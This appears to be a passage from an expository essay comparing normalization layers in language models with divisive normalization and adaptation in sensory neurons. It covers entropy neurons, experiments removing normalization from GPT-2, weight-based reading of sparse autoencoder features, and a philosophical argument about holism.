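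The constant under the square root determines whether the output depends on the input's overall size. RMSNorm turns both (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), fully compensating for the difference in size. With a constant of 1, the first entries would be 1.41 and 0.20, so the weaker input would still produce a weaker output. In Heeger's model, V1 neurons have a substantial constant of this kind, so their responses still depend on contrast when contrast is low.

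Neither type of layer has any memory. If two conversations produce the same activation at a token, the normalized activation is also the same, so context can affect it only through what attention has already added. This makes a normalization layer more like the immediate suppression of one grating by another than like adaptation that outlasts the stimulus. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, which models human selective listening, uses layer normalization for a similar reason. Layer normalization depends on the current stimulus instead of the training distribution, so it resembles sensory normalization more closely than batch normalization does.

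The similarity of the formulas doesn't imply a shared purpose. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that engineers introduced normalization layers to make networks learn faster, while divisive normalization came from observations of neural responses. Neuronal adaptation did inspire the normalization method in Lin's *Regularity Normalization* (2021), but standard language models don't use that method.

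Apart from the fixed weights γ_i, RMSNorm multiplies a token's whole activation by one positive number, so a single normalization step can shrink the signal along a direction but can't reverse its sign. We can infer from this formula that the reversed factuality scores in the chakras conversation need some other cause, such as what the attention and feedforward layers add.

### Neurons that act through the final normalization

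The last normalization layer comes just before the model computes its logits, the scores it converts into a probability for each possible next token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons that use this layer to change how confident the model is. These "entropy neurons" have large output weights, but they write almost entirely along directions that barely affect the logits. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, about a dozen of the activation's 768 dimensions have this little effect.

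The earlier example shows how such a neuron works. Suppose one word's logit equals the first entry and another's equals its negative. At (2, 0, 0, 0) the logits are 2 and −2, and the first word has a probability of 98%. If a neuron adds 4 to the second and third entries, the logits become 0.67 and −0.67. The first word is still more likely, but its probability falls to 79%.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the effect on the model's loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token. They repeated the test while holding the normalization divisor constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some of them little of the effect remained when the divisor was held constant. They found entropy neurons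 in models from five families, including a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

Entropy neurons are probably the closest match to divisive normalization in a language model. In Heeger's model, a grating at right angles to a neuron's preferred orientation gives it no drive but enlarges its divisor. Similarly, an entropy neuron has little direct effect on the logits but enlarges the divisor that scales them. Context can also control this effect. When text repeats itself, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence in its prediction of the next repeated token, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

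### Models without normalization

If context changed a unit's response mainly through normalization, removing normalization should have a large effect. Heimersheim replaced the divisor in GPT-2 Small with a constant, its average over several texts. Earlier work had found that the divisor varies little between texts, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, so the threefold change in the worked example is probably unusual for an ordinary token in GPT-2.

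Replacing all the divisors at once still broke the model. Heimersheim instead removed them one by one while training the model further, on about 500 million tokens in total. The final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) gradually removed all the normalization layers together instead of one after another. The table gives the losses on web text, where lower is better.

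| GPT-2 size | Normalization kept | All removed in turn | All but the final layer faded out | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

An increase of 0.03 in the loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 3% less probability, measured by the geometric mean. This effect of the removal is small, though Baroni and colleagues found that longer training did not eliminate it.

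Rare inputs were more of a problem. On a broader collection of text, the largest model without normalization had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but a mean loss of 130, because it made extremely confident wrong predictions on a few sequences. Kanavalau and colleagues' version without normalization had a mean loss of only 2.65 on the same collection, so removing normalization doesn't have to cause such failures.

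These experiments show that a GPT-2 model can learn to work without normalization. But the other weights had time to compensate, so the original model may still have used it. A physiologist who disabled inhibition and tested the animal after months of recovery would face the same problem. None of these studies removed normalization from a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might depend on it more.

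Normalization can also affect interpretation even when it has little effect on the loss. A common method for estimating how much one part of a model contributes to a logit treats the final normalization divisor as constant. In the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates for attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) were off by an average of 49% of the true effect. Without normalization, the error was zero. Removing normalization did not improve a second method, which estimates the effect of swapping activations between two texts. Baroni and colleagues conclude that this method's errors come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

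The model without normalization was also more confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their average values no longer changed the loss, as expected if these neurons act through the divisor. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large to be explained only by these neurons losing their effect.

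Kanavalau and colleagues explain that the final normalization layer has a special role during training because it prevents the model from lowering its loss simply by enlarging its activations. If the correct word already has the highest logit, scaling up all the logits makes the prediction more confident and lowers the loss. For example, if two words have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%, and doubling both logits raises this to 88%. Without the final normalization, the logits grew rapidly unless the researchers added a penalty on the size of the activations.

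### Whether a model with fixed weights can adapt

A neuron can adapt without any change in its connections, as salamander ganglion cells do when their voltage drifts. If we treat a language model's current token as the stimulus and the context as the recent past, a unit that responds differently to the same token in different contexts seems to fit the definition of adaptation.

One can object that a language model, unlike an adapted neuron, has no state of its own to carry into the next input. Its activations are a fixed function of the whole input, so its response returns to its original value as soon as someone clears the context. During generation, a model usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, but it can recompute them from the text, so storing them only saves time.

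As with neurons, this disagreement is partly about how much of the past counts as the stimulus. But even if only the current token counts, the causes of the change differ. Contrast adaptation depends on a summary of the past, so two different noise sequences with the same standard deviation lead to about the same gain. The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues used mostly affected questions on their own topic, so the change there depended on what particular sentences meant.

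The word grids of Park and colleagues are closer to adaptation, because the new layout depends on how often words follow one another over a long list. To test for adaptation, a researcher could generate several contexts with the same statistics but different tokens or a different order, and compare a unit's responses to the same final token. If the responses agree, the unit follows the statistics, and "adaptation" is a reasonable description. If they depend on a particular sentence, it is clearer to say that the unit uses its context. Either way, it would be misleading to say that the unit itself has changed.

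### Which tests transfer

Using a common test stimulus works well with language models, and is easier than with neurons. A ganglion cell begins to recover as soon as the adapting stimulus ends, and each test flash can alter its state. With a language model, a researcher can process a context once and add each test question to a separate copy of the processed context, so no question affects another. Repeating an input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so researchers do not need to average over repeated trials. A small sample of texts can still be unrepresentative.

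Switching between stimulus sets is only partly useful as a test for language models. In a neuron, a gradual change in response after a switch can reveal a hidden state. We already know that a language model's response can depend on the entire context, but the test still shows how many tokens the model needs before its response settles.

Testing whether a description fitted on one set of inputs predicts responses to another works in much the same way for neurons and language models, but failure is easier to interpret in a language model. If the prediction fails for a neuron, the cell could have changed or the description could have been too simple. A language model unit has fixed weights, so if the label or probe is meant to be a fixed function of the same input the unit receives, failure means that the label or probe is too simple or badly estimated.

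Researchers can also intervene on a network in ways they can't with a recorded neuron. They can delete one sentence from a unit's history and rerun everything after it. They can also hold a divisor constant while the rest of the model runs normally, as Stolfo and colleagues did. Holding the divisor constant in a V1 cell would separate a change in the pool's activity from a change in the drive, but no one can do this without disturbing something else.

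### Reading a feature from its weights

Researchers can also study a feature without choosing any texts. Liu and Deng (2026) did this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* by using the encoder and decoder weights that define each feature of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder weights determine what activates the feature, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Comparing the encoder weights with the model's representation of each input token shows which tokens should activate the feature. Multiplying the decoder weights by the matrix that produces the logits shows which output tokens the feature makes more likely.

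The top output tokens for one feature in Gemma-2-9B included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out clearly from the rest. About a quarter of the model's features met this standard on the output side. The exact share means little, because it fell from 51% to 10% as they made the thresholds stricter.

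They then checked whether the weights predicted real effects. For up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers across two models, they set the feature to zero on a text that activated it strongly. The median change in the logit of its top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. When they instead set to zero other features of similar size, active at the same position in the same text, the median change was between 0.02 and 0.13. This is good evidence that the lists describe what these features do, at least where they are strongly active.

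Many features can't be read as lists of tokens. Some mainly influence which positions the next attention layer attends to, and zeroing these changed the attention pattern far more than zeroing matched features. Token lists would also be a poor way to find features that depend on a phrase, like the one Ronge and colleagues found active on "poison" after "cup of". In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed the input-token test after the first third of the layers, possibly because the residual stream there contains much more than the current token.

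*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) addresses this limitation for a model's first layer by using the weights and a single calibration text to find neurons that respond to context. The paper argues that because its results are properties of the model and not of the dataset, they are less vulnerable to the misleading patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

Normalization also complicates reading the weights. The true divisor depends on everything else in the residual stream, but Liu and Deng normalized each feature as if it were alone. For attention scores, this ranked features nearly the same as no normalization did, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 depending on the layer. They did not compare it with the real divisor, which would require running texts through the model. For a feature's direct contribution to the logits, the formula implies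 that the divisor changes the size of the contribution but not the order of the tokens. The weights alone can therefore show which words a feature promotes, but not how strongly it promotes them in a given context.

### Whether features have meaning on their own

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) defends holism, the view that expressions get their meanings from their relations to other expressions. Language models seem to fit holism because they place words with similar meanings close together. Grindrod argues against the picture that a list of labelled features suggests, in which each feature has its own meaning and the model builds the meanings of words from these features. "King", for example, might combine features for masculine, royal and leader.

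Sparse autoencoders can rebuild a model's activations by adding features, but Grindrod argues that this doesn't make the features parts of a meaning. If someone printed every English word and cut each sheet into ten columns, they could rebuild many words from shared columns, but they couldn't learn what the words mean from the columns. The evidence that features are parts of a meaning is better than it is for the columns, because the features have interpretable labels. But many features in Grindrod's samples, such as those for air conditioning systems and aviation regulations, are too specialized to be basic parts.

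The features also depend on dictionary size. A small autoencoder might learn separate features for red, blue, circle and square, while a larger one might learn "red circle" and "blue square" so that fewer features are active at once. Training can also produce a feature for women's names other than "Lily" if "Lily" already has its own feature. Spike-triggered covariance has a related ambiguity, since different pairs of filters can describe the same cell equally well.

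Grindrod proposes instead that we treat features like words, as points in a network of similarities. This requires the features to be countable, but between any two directions in the activations there is always a third. Grindrod replies that meaning is at least partly discrete, so we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning.

That is plausible, but the usual labelling method can't confirm it, because annotators found patterns for most random directions in BERT and might well find one for the halfway direction too. Setting the direction to zero and measuring the effect on the output, as Liu and Deng did for features, would be a stricter test of whether the model uses it.

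Holism is also different from the claim that a feature's meaning changes with context. A bishop in chess is defined by its relations to the board and the other pieces, but it stays a bishop throughout the game. A feature could likewise get its meaning from its relations to other features and keep that meaning through a long conversation. The reversed probe that Lampinen and colleagues found is evidence about whether a direction's meaning is stable, but it gives little reason to prefer holism to its rivals.
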